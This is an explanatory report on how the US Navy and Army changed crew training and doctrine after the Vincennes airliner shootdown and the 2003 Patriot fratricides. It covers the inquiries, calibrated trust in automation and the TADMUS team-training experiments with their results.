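# How the US Navy and Army changed crew training and doctrine after the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and whether it worked

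## Background: the shootdowns and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

Aegis is the air defence system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Both connect a radar and a computer to guided missiles, and both give a small crew a few minutes, sometimes only about one, to decide whether to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In the opening weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three aircrew. Both services then changed how they trained crews and what they asked operators to do, so that crews would rely on the machine as much as it deserved and no more. Whether the changes worked depends partly on what had gone wrong, which was different in each service.

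### What the computer does and what the crew does

The Aegis radar finds aircraft at long range, and the computer opens a track for each one, recording its position, speed, height and assigned type. The computer follows many tracks at once, passes them to other ships and combines them with other information on the crew's displays. The crew works in the combat information center, where officers monitor the air and sea and direct the ship in combat. Operators there select a track and read its details from a text panel on their consoles. The captain and his senior officers mostly watch large screens, which in 1988 showed a track's position, course and speed but not its current height. The consoles also show the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Airliners answer it too, on a civil mode.

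Aegis does not identify the type of aircraft it is tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and wrote that identification was still a matter for human judgment. The crew has to make that judgment quickly. On 3 July 1988, the whole episode took 7 minutes and 8 seconds from radar detection to impact, and the captain had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

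Patriot's computer takes on more of the identifying. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. The computer sorts tracks into kinds, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, largely by how the object flies. The crew supplies what the computer lacks: whose object it is, what friendly traffic is nearby and whether the rules allow an attack. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if a human authorises it, and in automatic mode unless a human stops it. He adds that an engagement with a ballistic missile is too fast and too complex for people to carry out step by step. Crews therefore use automatic mode for missiles, and their job is reduced to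 noticing, within a minute or so, that something is wrong.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. At 06:47 Greenwich time an Iran Air Airbus A300 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's airlines and military shared. Its route led towards the cruiser. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same field, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Three minutes after the take-off one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center.

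The airliner's transponder sent a civil code throughout, and the Aegis computer recorded only that code. But the sailor in charge of identification saw a military reply on a separate indicator, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the reply came from a different aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the indicator did not follow a selected track automatically. For almost 90 seconds it continued to monitor the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen.

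As the aircraft came within 15 nautical miles, the petty officer who relayed information on air tracks began to report that it was descending, but it was climbing. The ship's tapes recorded it at 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,370 at 12 miles and 12,950 at 10 miles, when the first missile was launched. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators compared one such memory with the tapes and found that the airliner did pass 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell toward the water.

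The officer who advised the captain on the air battle had a text panel in front of him that would have shown the climb. He passed on the reports of a descent without checking them, and testified that he had no reason to doubt the men who made them. Captain Will Rogers, whose own display was showing the gunboats, turned the firing key. About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft on radar. Some of its crew took it for an airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. It is uncertain how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Crowe doubted that this information alone would have settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal.

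### The Tornado and the Hornet

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at them. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and fired.

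The RAF's board of inquiry found a long chain of contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's programmers had written criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles that were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably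 have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the existing rules, according to a military news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003). Published accounts of his death differ slightly. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which entered a missile track. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the center ordered two missiles launched.

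Hawley describes the end differently. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a Patriot can fire once its launchers are ready. An interceptor launched, searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, and found the Hornet. In both accounts, people acted on a hostile missile that was not there.

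Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces.

### Misread data and wrong classifications

In 1988 the Vincennes crew misreported what the ship's computer correctly showed, while in 2003 Patriot crews accepted wrong information from their computers. Fogarty said that Rogers might not have fired had he taken his tactical information from the ship's computer alone. But in March 2003 a Patriot crew relied on its computer alone and fired at the Tornado.

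So the two cases need different fixes, and the obvious lesson for each service is bad advice for the other. A Navy crew that tells its captain the opposite of what its own equipment has recorded needs better displays and the habit of checking spoken reports against the screen, especially when a report has just changed the picture. A Patriot crew with a false missile on its display needs to know which objects the computer tends to confuse, and it needs information from outside the battery and permission to hesitate, because reading the display more carefully won't help. An Army board later criticised the training that had left crews without much of this. Better software would also help, and training can't replace it.

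The line between the cases is not perfectly clean. The stray military reply in 1988 reached the crew through equipment that was awkward to use, so the machine had some part in that error. People wrote the criteria that led to the false classifications of 2003, and in Hawley's account the Hornet was shot down because of a misunderstanding about what an order would do. In both the Vincennes and Hornet cases, people took agreement as confirmation, though much of it may have been the same mistake repeated. On Vincennes, three other watchstanders supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. In the Hornet case, near Karbala, two batteries and a headquarters reassured one another.

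### Calibrated trust

Psychologists who study automation have a vocabulary for these failures. Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the present situation warrants. Overtrust, which they also call automation misuse, means relying on it more than that, and undertrust means relying on it less, for example by withholding fire that the machine correctly advises. Automation bias is narrower: the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. (Hawley uses that term more loosely, for unwarranted reliance in general.)

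All of these describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the equipment. Nobody on Vincennes thought Aegis was unreliable, but the officers closest to the decision relied on what they heard over their headsets instead of the data on their consoles, which amounted to undertrust. The Patriot crews are the standard example of overtrust. A single outcome is poor evidence of either, though, because a crew that relies on its equipment the right amount will still sometimes be wrong, and a careless crew will usually avoid a bad outcome.

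Under supervisory control, the machine runs the process while the human monitors it and steps in when needed. Patriot operators have this role in automatic mode, while in semi-automatic mode they still decide whether to fire. Hawley calls supervisory control effective only where soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, which rules out a crew that approves whatever the computer recommends. He also warns that in a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who insist on examining every shot will fall behind and let missiles through.

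### One classification, two wars

The same machine can deserve different amounts of trust in different situations, because the share of its alarms that are real depends partly on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the air. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computer wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties and never misses a real missile. It would then raise about 4.1 false alarms and 9 true ones, so about 69% of its alarms would be real.

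Suppose the same machine is used in a war where the enemy fires 500 missiles and friendly aircraft fly only 1,000 sorties. The expected number of false alarms falls to 0.1, so 500 of the 500.1 expected alarms are real. In general, with M missiles, N friendly sorties and a false classification rate of f per sortie, the share of alarms that are real is M ÷ (M + f × N). This share depends on the war, which determines M and N, as well as on the machine and its settings, which determine f.

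The assumed rate is a guess, so it is worth varying:

| False missile classifications | Real share of alarms: 9 missiles, 41,000 sorties | Real share of alarms: 500 missiles, 1,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | 69% | 99.98% |
| 1 per 100,000 sorties | 96% | 99.998% |

The answer hardly changes in the heavy attack, but in the Iraqi case an alarm could be anything from usually false to nearly always true, so a crew there needed to know how often its computer made this mistake. The real rate in 2003 is not public. Two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but that leaves out any errors that did not end in a launch.

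An error rate of one in 10,000 does not necessarily mean the machine was bad. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with some 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, the possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every sortie had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and four false alarms would be one error in roughly 600,000. The board thought that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, would be needed against a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq.

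Whether a crew should fire when an alarm has a 69% chance of being real depends on how bad each mistake would be. At 69%, the odds that the alarm is real are about 2.2 to 1, so firing at once is the better choice unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 2.2 times as bad as letting a missile through. In the heavy attack, the odds are 5,000 to 1. The lower figure does justify a check if the crew has a few seconds to spare. In the heavy attack, the same check would almost never change the decision, and the delay might mean losing a city block or an airfield.

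The 69% is also an average across different kinds of alarm. All nine true engagements were with ballistic missiles. The only US launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile in that campaign hit the Tornado, so an alarm of that kind deserved much less trust than the 69% suggests, and even less when the track was descending towards a friendly air base. The symbol on the display looks the same whatever the odds that it is correct. A crew has to learn those odds from training, flight schedules and its headquarters, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was talking to its headquarters through a neighbour's radio.

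## What the Navy's inquiry blamed and what it ordered, 1988 to 1990

The Navy's reforms began with an inquiry led by Rear Admiral Fogarty, who reached Bahrain with his team on 5 July 1988, held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July and signed his report on 28 July. Three endorsers, who could overrule him, then reviewed it: General Crist on 5 August, Admiral Crowe on 18 August and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, on 19 August. The U.S. Department of Defense published their comments with the report. The comments matter as much as Fogarty's text because the endorsers decided which of his recommendations went forward.

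### How stress became the explanation

Fogarty settled on stress largely by ruling out other causes. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner correctly, and he found no equipment or maintenance fault that had contributed. He also judged the crew adequately trained and, apart from one post, experienced and qualified. Several sailors remembered seeing something different from what the consoles had displayed. He asked Navy medical officers to help explain the discrepancy, but they arrived after the hearings had closed.

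Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, task fixation (attention locked onto one job) and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. He called the pattern "scenario fulfillment". After the petty officer who relayed information on air tracks heard of a military IFF reply, he expected an attack by an F-14 and unintentionally made later readings fit. The error spread because the petty officer, who thought the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, took the lead himself, and everyone accepted his reports. Crist concluded that putting an inexperienced officer in that post had in effect removed a second check on the information.

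Fogarty also allowed for a simpler error, in which the petty officer called out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures on his text panel. Because an approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, ranges heard as altitudes would sound like a descent. Fixed wording for reports or a clearer panel would help prevent such mistakes whether or not the operator was under stress.

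Fogarty's report had said only that human failings under stress may have contributed to the shootdown. On 6 October five psychologists, testifying to a House panel for the American Psychological Association, said that they clearly had. The psychologists asked for research money, and Congress authorised TADMUS, the Navy's research programme on decisions under stress. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, objects that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report, so his speculation became a finding without new evidence. Roberts, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, also cites Captain Rogers's memoir, which quotes a Navy medical team that visited the ship. The team thought it highly implausible that five or more experienced people would all misperceive data in the same way, and it recommended no change in crew or procedures.

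That quotation comes through Rogers, who had a stake in it. Roberts also seems to treat two medical assessments as one, since the visiting team left on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed his report. The move towards stress research began before the psychologists testified. By then Crist had approved Fogarty's proposal for a study of stress and suggested adding a stress-management programme and simulated battles that measured how people coped with overload. If the equipment had worked and the crew had been adequately trained, the obvious thing left to improve was how people performed under pressure.

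### What Fogarty proposed and the endorsers accepted

Fogarty's main training proposal addressed the civilian air traffic around the ship. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf, and he doubted that a single ship could keep its information on them current. He wanted a fleet-wide identification matrix for telling airliners from military aircraft, and exercises to go with it. In live missile exercises, some target drones would fly like airliners, with the proper codes, close to simulated enemies. Aircraft that normally played the attacker would sometimes play airliners instead. This comes closer than anything else in the inquiry to training for calibrated trust, because a crew that can shoot at the wrong target in an exercise can learn how reliable its evidence is.

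He asked the Navy to reassess the large screen displays so that they could show altitude, and to find a way to make the IFF indicator follow a selected track. Either change might have interrupted the errors of 3 July. Crowe wanted to go further. He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis mock-up on Wallops Island, Virginia, and it seemed to their "inexperienced eyes" that a captain needed the crucial information set apart from the rest. Crowe also wanted that information on the large screen, so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to keep looking from one display to another.

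Carlucci approved the recommendations as the other endorsers had modified them, and sent the report to the Secretary of the Navy for action. The inquiry's papers end there, so they don't record which changes reached the fleet. In the table, "Not established" means the outcome is still unknown.

| Proposal | Did the endorsers agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Study stress on crews of ships like Vincennes, including possible psychological profiles | Yes; Crist suggested adding stress management and better simulations | Stress research, through TADMUS; profiles not established |
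| Train among civil air traffic, with a fleet-wide identification matrix | Yes | Not established |
| Review IFF operator training and advise all Aegis ships | Yes | Not established |
| Reassess the large screens so that they can show altitude | Yes; Crowe added a "climbing or descending" indication and a wider review of the displays | Not established |
| Find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track | Yes | Not established |
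| Find out why two internal voice circuits degraded under load | Yes | Not established |
| Strengthen the coordinator's post on Vincennes, and relieve the captain's air adviser of radio duty | Yes | Not established |
| Brief ships entering the Gulf more fully on airliners | Yes | Not established |
| Reword the radio warnings to aircraft | No; Crist thought the Gulf task force's revised wording adequate | The task force had issued its own version |
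| Tell Iran that US ships would presume aircraft harmless only above 25,000 feet | No | Crist said that the matter was already going through the UN's civil aviation agency |
| Have a senior officer confirm important reports, such as a descent | Crowe's own addition | Not established |
| Correct the guidance that labelled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" | Crist's own decision, for his command | Not established |

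Most of the Navy-wide items asked for a study, a review or an advisory, and the Navy could complete a study without changing any consoles. Press reports sometimes made the proposals sound firmer than they were. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the panel urged the Navy to establish a psychological profile for sailors on ships like the Vincennes, but Fogarty had asked only that a study address the possibility.

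### Tests in which the crew knew what was coming

Two days before Fogarty signed, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticised the Navy's testing of Aegis. GAO published its report, *Weapons Testing* (1988), on 26 July, but had finished the fieldwork in March, before the shootdown. It reviewed operational tests of six weapons and found significant limits on how realistically the tests of five, including Aegis, had stressed the people involved.

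The auditors were examining Aegis for a new class of destroyer that would not go to sea until 1990, so they relied on land-based trials and earlier sea trials with cruisers such as USS Ticonderoga, a sister ship of Vincennes. Ordinary crews ran the sea trials, unlike the hand-picked crews that the auditors found in some other programmes, but they had a good deal of warning. Before each jamming test, aircraft dropped chaff (material that clutters a radar picture) and left the area, which gave away the time and direction. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the drones, so operators could work out the type of drone. Safety rules and the layout of the range limited the drones to a predictable sector, and Navy testers told the auditors that it took no "mental magician" to know the direction.

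The testers contended that warning the crew was irrelevant because Aegis can run without human intervention. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the radar and missiles can stop a drone. But on 3 July people had to work out what the aircraft was, which a crew doesn't have to do when it knows its next contact will be a target.

Representative Denny Smith, one of the members of Congress who had requested the review, made a stronger criticism than GAO, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* that Aegis crews had "never been stressed realistically" during operational tests. GAO's published finding covered only trials of the weapon on a few ships and did not establish how hard the Vincennes crew had trained. The Los Angeles Times article also reported that the crew had trained with the Aegis radar for a full year, and that its drills before deployment included a hostile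 aircraft approaching through airspace shared with commercial flights.

So the crew had practised something like the problem it later got wrong. It is unclear how demanding that drill was. Carlucci said that a simulator could not reproduce the number of voices in the earphones or the surroundings of a real fight. In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988) told a House panel in September that the auditors had reached the general conclusion that the tests tended to overstate performance and that performance under more realistic stress remained unknown. Her testimony is a good argument for more realistic exercises, but it can't show whether stress caused the error on Vincennes.

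### Whether stress was the right target

Crowe and Carlucci defended Rogers by arguing that the crew's mistakes had made little difference. Without the F-14 label, Crowe wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. This argument also weakens the case for the reforms that the two men approved that week, because if the "assumed hostile" label would have led to a launch anyway, calmer operators and better screens would not have saved the airliner.

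On that reasoning, the last item in the table is the most important. The Gulf task force's directives had ships treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy before anyone had looked at the data. Crist said he would have the guidance corrected.

Crowe's argument probably goes too far. A captain who heard that the aircraft was climbing and sending only a civil code would have had better reasons to wait, and the captain of the frigate Sides, in the same task force, judged it no threat. But the comparison with Sides doesn't show that stress explains the captains' different judgments. Vincennes was in a gun battle and Sides was not, so the comparison fits both the stress explanation and the view that the avoidable mistake was the battle itself.

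Critics of Rogers took the second view. In July 1992 John Barry of Newsweek and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer, working with ABC's "Nightline", accused the Navy of covering up a fiasco caused by an overeager captain and a panicked crew. According to Roberts, they relied on evidence that the ship had been in Iranian territorial waters and on interviews with Navy officers and crewmen, some of whom called Vincennes a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble. Crowe told the House Armed Services Committee that month that the United States had not been trying to provoke Iranian attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992). His denial concerned national policy more than Rogers's temperament.

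Some evidence in the 1988 record favors Captain Rogers. Fogarty found that the Iranian boats had fired on the ship's helicopter first, and Crowe noted that Vincennes had permission to engage them. Rogers also could have fired on the aircraft sooner. He had permission to engage at 20 miles, and his air adviser asked him to do so, but he held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that matched a fighter. This delay is hard to reconcile with the view that he was eager to shoot at anything in the air.

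The charge of aggressiveness is therefore stronger for the gunboats than for the airliner, but the gun battle caused much of the strain that Fogarty blamed. If Rogers could have avoided that battle, stress training would prepare crews for a situation their captain need not have entered. The remedy would then also include the choice of captains and the orders about when to close with small boats. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, and the endorsers agreed. Those rules dated from the attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, after which commanders were to understand that they need not wait to be shot at before firing.

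Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), argues that stress mattered less than the crew's failure to tell two aircraft apart. A US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was descending in the area, and Dotterway believes that its track number and the airliner's were swapped, so operators who reported a descent were reading real data about the wrong aircraft. This would explain why several people at separate consoles remembered a descent. If so, better handling of track numbers would matter more than stress training.

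The theory has weaknesses. Dotterway worked partly from interviews with Rogers, and Roberts, who writes favourably about the thesis, was its principal adviser. Fogarty had found that no second aircraft shared the airliner's number, 4131, on the ships' data link. That rules out one kind of mix-up, though an operator could still have called up some other number by mistake. The cause of the false reports of a descent remains unsettled, and a programme built on stress alone would have relied on one unproven explanation.

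### What followed from censuring no one

Fogarty had recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. Crist overruled him and censured the captain's air adviser in a non-punitive letter, which was private, stayed out of the officer's file and served to point out lessons. (The Los Angeles Times attributed the censure to Fogarty's panel, but the endorsements show that it was Crist's.) Crowe replied that the officer's performance did not amount to culpability and that the publicity had made a private letter impossible. Carlucci had the censure withdrawn, which surprised many naval officers.

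The withdrawal affected more than one officer's career, because a censure would have shown other officers in the job that they were expected to check their own consoles. Crist had criticised the adviser for not checking his. But Crowe called it an "absolute necessity" for senior officers to rely on their teams, since nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. He still thought that the captain's air adviser or the coordinator should confirm a report that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire.

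The two positions are compatible, because a crew has time for one extra look at the report that matters most. But Crowe made the point while discussing how Vincennes should improve, and left her captain and his superiors to act on it. Fogarty's recommendations about the organisation of the combat information center were also addressed only to that ship. Officers on other Aegis cruisers depended on spoken reports too, but none of the approved recommendations required them to take the extra look.

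## The Navy's research on stress and team training, 1990 to 2000

The Office of Naval Technology planned TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) in 1990, and two Navy laboratories carried it out. The San Diego laboratory studied how officers make decisions and designed displays to help them, while the Orlando laboratory developed training. Contractors ran several of the experiments. Officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, served as subjects and wrote some of the analyses.

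*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the TADMUS programme to Vincennes and to the frigate USS Stark, whose captain in 1987 took an approaching aircraft to be harmless and held his fire before it attacked. Training that simply made crews slower to shoot would have helped on Vincennes but done harm on Stark. Riffenburgh (1991), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study*, wrote that the aim was to help people make decisions in stressful situations, and complained that some thought it was to reduce the stress itself.

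Sperry (1995), a Navy lieutenant, wrote in the thesis *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* that the goal was to virtually eliminate catastrophic failures, especially in telling hostile aircraft from others. No laboratory trial could have shown that this goal had been met, because such failures are rare at sea and a trial lasts a few hours.

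The San Diego researchers also adopted the inquiry's explanation of the crew's mistakes. In *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams*, Hutchins and Duffy (1992) suggested that the Vincennes operators had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. This was still a guess about the Vincennes, but a 1993 study in the programme found strong evidence of confirmation bias and several similar errors among experienced naval air defence personnel, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

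### Six computers for a combat information center

The researchers needed a simulator quickly, so they adapted one that the Navy had developed in 1984 to train teams in hunting submarines. The new system, DEFTT (Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams), linked six personal computers to a workstation from which an experimenter ran the scenario. Each computer simulated one post on an Aegis cruiser. The captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fighting for the captain, had simulated Aegis displays. The anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor worked at consoles for managing tracks. The electronic warfare supervisor watched for radar signals from other ships and aircraft.

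An operator who selected a track could read its course, speed, altitude and IFF replies from a text panel, as operators could on Vincennes. The team talked over headsets, and staff played the battle group commander and foreign pilots.

Riffenburgh describes an early scenario in which the cruiser is escorting a US command ship, USS La Salle, in the Persian Gulf. An aircraft appears from behind Iran's mountains at 8,000 feet, flying erratically, and doesn't answer challenges. The crew then picks up a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping internment in Iran. At 32 nautical miles, the last point at which the crew can react, the aircraft has descended to 5,000 feet and is heading for La Salle at 400 knots.

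Most of the ambiguity came from ordinary facts about each aircraft. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly explain that a crew with full information would weigh about a dozen of these facts, few of them conclusive on their own. Officers generally discount aircraft above 20,000 feet and worry more about those below 10,000, but many fly in between. Iran Air Flight 655 was at 12,950 feet when Vincennes launched its missiles. The researchers made scenarios harder by adding contacts, which raised the workload, or by giving less information about them, which raised the ambiguity.

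In most scenarios the suspicious aircraft flew away without revealing its pilot's intentions. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski 1993) defended this as realistic, since many encounters at sea end the same way. But it also meant that a team could finish a session without finding out whether it had been right to believe the evidence, and people need that feedback to learn how much to trust such evidence.

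### Scoring decisions that had no right answer

Riffenburgh planned to score teams against the judgment of a panel of very experienced officers. The panel would go through each scenario, stop at each decision point and agree on a value for every possible reading of the situation. A team's score would be the total value of its choices as a percentage of the best possible total. In his example, three readings are worth 10, 2 and −20. In a scenario with two such decision points, a team that picks the best reading at one and the middling one at the other scores 12 out of 20, or 60%, while a team that picks the best and the worst scores −50%. The heavy penalty is sensible because some misreadings are far worse than others. Riffenburgh was clear that the panel would establish what trained officers typically decide, and he did not claim that this was the right decision.

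Hutchins and Kowalski ran ten teams in a pilot study and found them hard to score because good moves were often optional. For instance, a captain unsure about an approaching aircraft can turn his ship and see whether the aircraft turns to follow. Only one team tried this. The researchers thought it would have been very effective, but they could not fairly mark down the teams that hadn't done it.

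They counted errors instead, and found 148 in observers' reports on the pilot sessions. The largest group was 33 cases in which a team lost track of the overall tactical picture. In 21 cases, nobody acted on information passed within the team. The errors most like those on Vincennes were less common. Teams failed to verify a reported track six times and failed to use reported sensor information five times.

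A closer analysis of the recordings found that, within a single scenario, team members several times used a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft they had declared hostile, both in reports and in orders to act. Dotterway had proposed a swap of this kind as the cause of the false descent reports on Vincennes. The laboratory result shows that trained people easily make this mistake under load, even without the danger of combat, but it doesn't show that he was right about 3 July.

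In later experiments, trained observers rated teams from 1 to 7 on two forms, one for performance (how well the team handled the contacts) and one for teamwork, such as backing each other up and passing information. Teams were mostly scored as units because Riffenburgh had found no published method for measuring each member's contribution to a team decision. The ratings were less reliable than they look. Near the end of the programme, Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on the performance form had been a major challenge, and they redesigned both the form and the raters' training.

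### Stress exposure training

In stress exposure training, sailors first learn how stress affects the body and attention, then learn techniques for controlling it, and finally practise in simulated combat as the pressure gradually rises. The techniques include relaxing tense muscles and turning one's thoughts from worry back to the task.

*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, by McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, includes a sample lesson in which a supervisor in the combat information center needs an aircraft's altitude, but the data link with other ships is down. In one version he shouts at the team, they become upset and nobody fixes the link. In the other he relaxes his neck muscles, tells himself he can handle the problem, finds out that the link's frequency has changed and restores it. The student then writes about similar moments in his own experience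 and tries out the techniques in a simulated exercise.

This advice is sound for someone who can't find an altitude. It would have helped less for the officers on Vincennes who had the altitude in front of them and did not look, because a calm officer can also believe a wrong report. The lesson doesn't teach officers to check such reports, though staying calm might make them more likely to do so.

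McCarthy and colleagues write that TADMUS experiments had shown that sailors could keep up their performance by using skills in stress management, teamwork and critical thinking. They cite the studies without giving the number of participants, the comparison group or the size of any gain, so the claim for stress training is hard to assess. Stress training also seems not to have been the Orlando laboratory's top priority. When Johnston and colleagues cut the programme's training down for a last trial, they counted 77 learning objectives and concentrated on the 66 that covered decision making and teamwork, rather than the 11 on managing stress.

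### Adapting to a heavier load

Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) addressed how a team's communication changes under a heavy workload. In quiet periods, team members ask each other for information. When they are busy, there is little time to ask, so strong teams switch to sending colleagues what they need before they request it. This works only if everyone has much the same picture of the situation and a fair idea of each other's jobs.

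The training first taught teams to recognise signs of stress in themselves and others. It then taught them to watch each other's workload, help overloaded colleagues and pass on information without being asked. Teams watched scripted videos of others doing this well and badly, then practised in two scenarios. In a fuller version, a prompt every three minutes reminded the tactical action officer to tell the team how he saw the situation, so that the others would need to report only what differed from his account.

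Alphatech, a contractor, ran the experiment in Monterey and at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. Of the twelve five-person teams, four took the basic training, four took the fuller version, and four were a control group that received no significant training. No one filled the captain's post. At Monterey the subjects came from all the services and included one civilian, though every tactical action officer had substantial experience in a Navy combat information center. Each team ran an easy and a hard scenario before and after the training. The results below come from *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994), a thesis by a Navy officer who had taken part in the experiment.

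| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Control | Basic training | Training with regular reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before | 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.69 |
| Performance after | 3.58 | 4.28 | 5.52 |
| Performance gain | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Teamwork before | 3.40 | 3.54 | 4.56 |
| Teamwork after | 3.53 | 4.26 | 5.42 |
| Teamwork gain | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The trained teams gained about 0.7 to 0.8 of a point more than the control teams on performance, and 0.6 to 0.7 more on teamwork. Green calculated that if the training had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments (p = 0.011 for performance and 0.008 for teamwork). These probabilities are probably too low, because he analysed 24 results, two from each team, as if they were independent, and two runs by the same five people tend to be similar.

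Gains also varied widely among the teams with basic training. The standard deviation was 1.13, larger than the average gain, so a few big improvements account for much of the result. The teams that received the regular reports started more than a point ahead of the others and gained 0.11 more than the teams with basic training. Green did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

He was uneasy about the ratings, too. Different observers scored the two sites, the patterns of scores differed, and he couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the teams and how much from the observers. The teamwork form also rated the kind of behaviour the training had just taught. A team can score well on passing information unasked even if the information is wrong.

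The level of stress in the scenario had no significant effect on either score, which was the most awkward result for a programme about stress. But Sperry analysed the same experiment and found that the harder scenarios made teams less teamwork-minded and worsened their communication. The two theses used different measures, and with so few teams neither result is firm. Green doubted that any laboratory could reproduce the stress of a ship at sea, where a single unidentified aircraft might strain a crew as much as a crowded screen.

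Green warned that subordinates who hear the senior officer's view in a report every three minutes may stop mentioning evidence against it, so he wanted crews trained to speak up when they disagreed. Sperry describes an earlier Alphatech experiment in Monterey that supports this concern. When team members received their leader's assessment, they communicated less, as intended, but their error rate rose.

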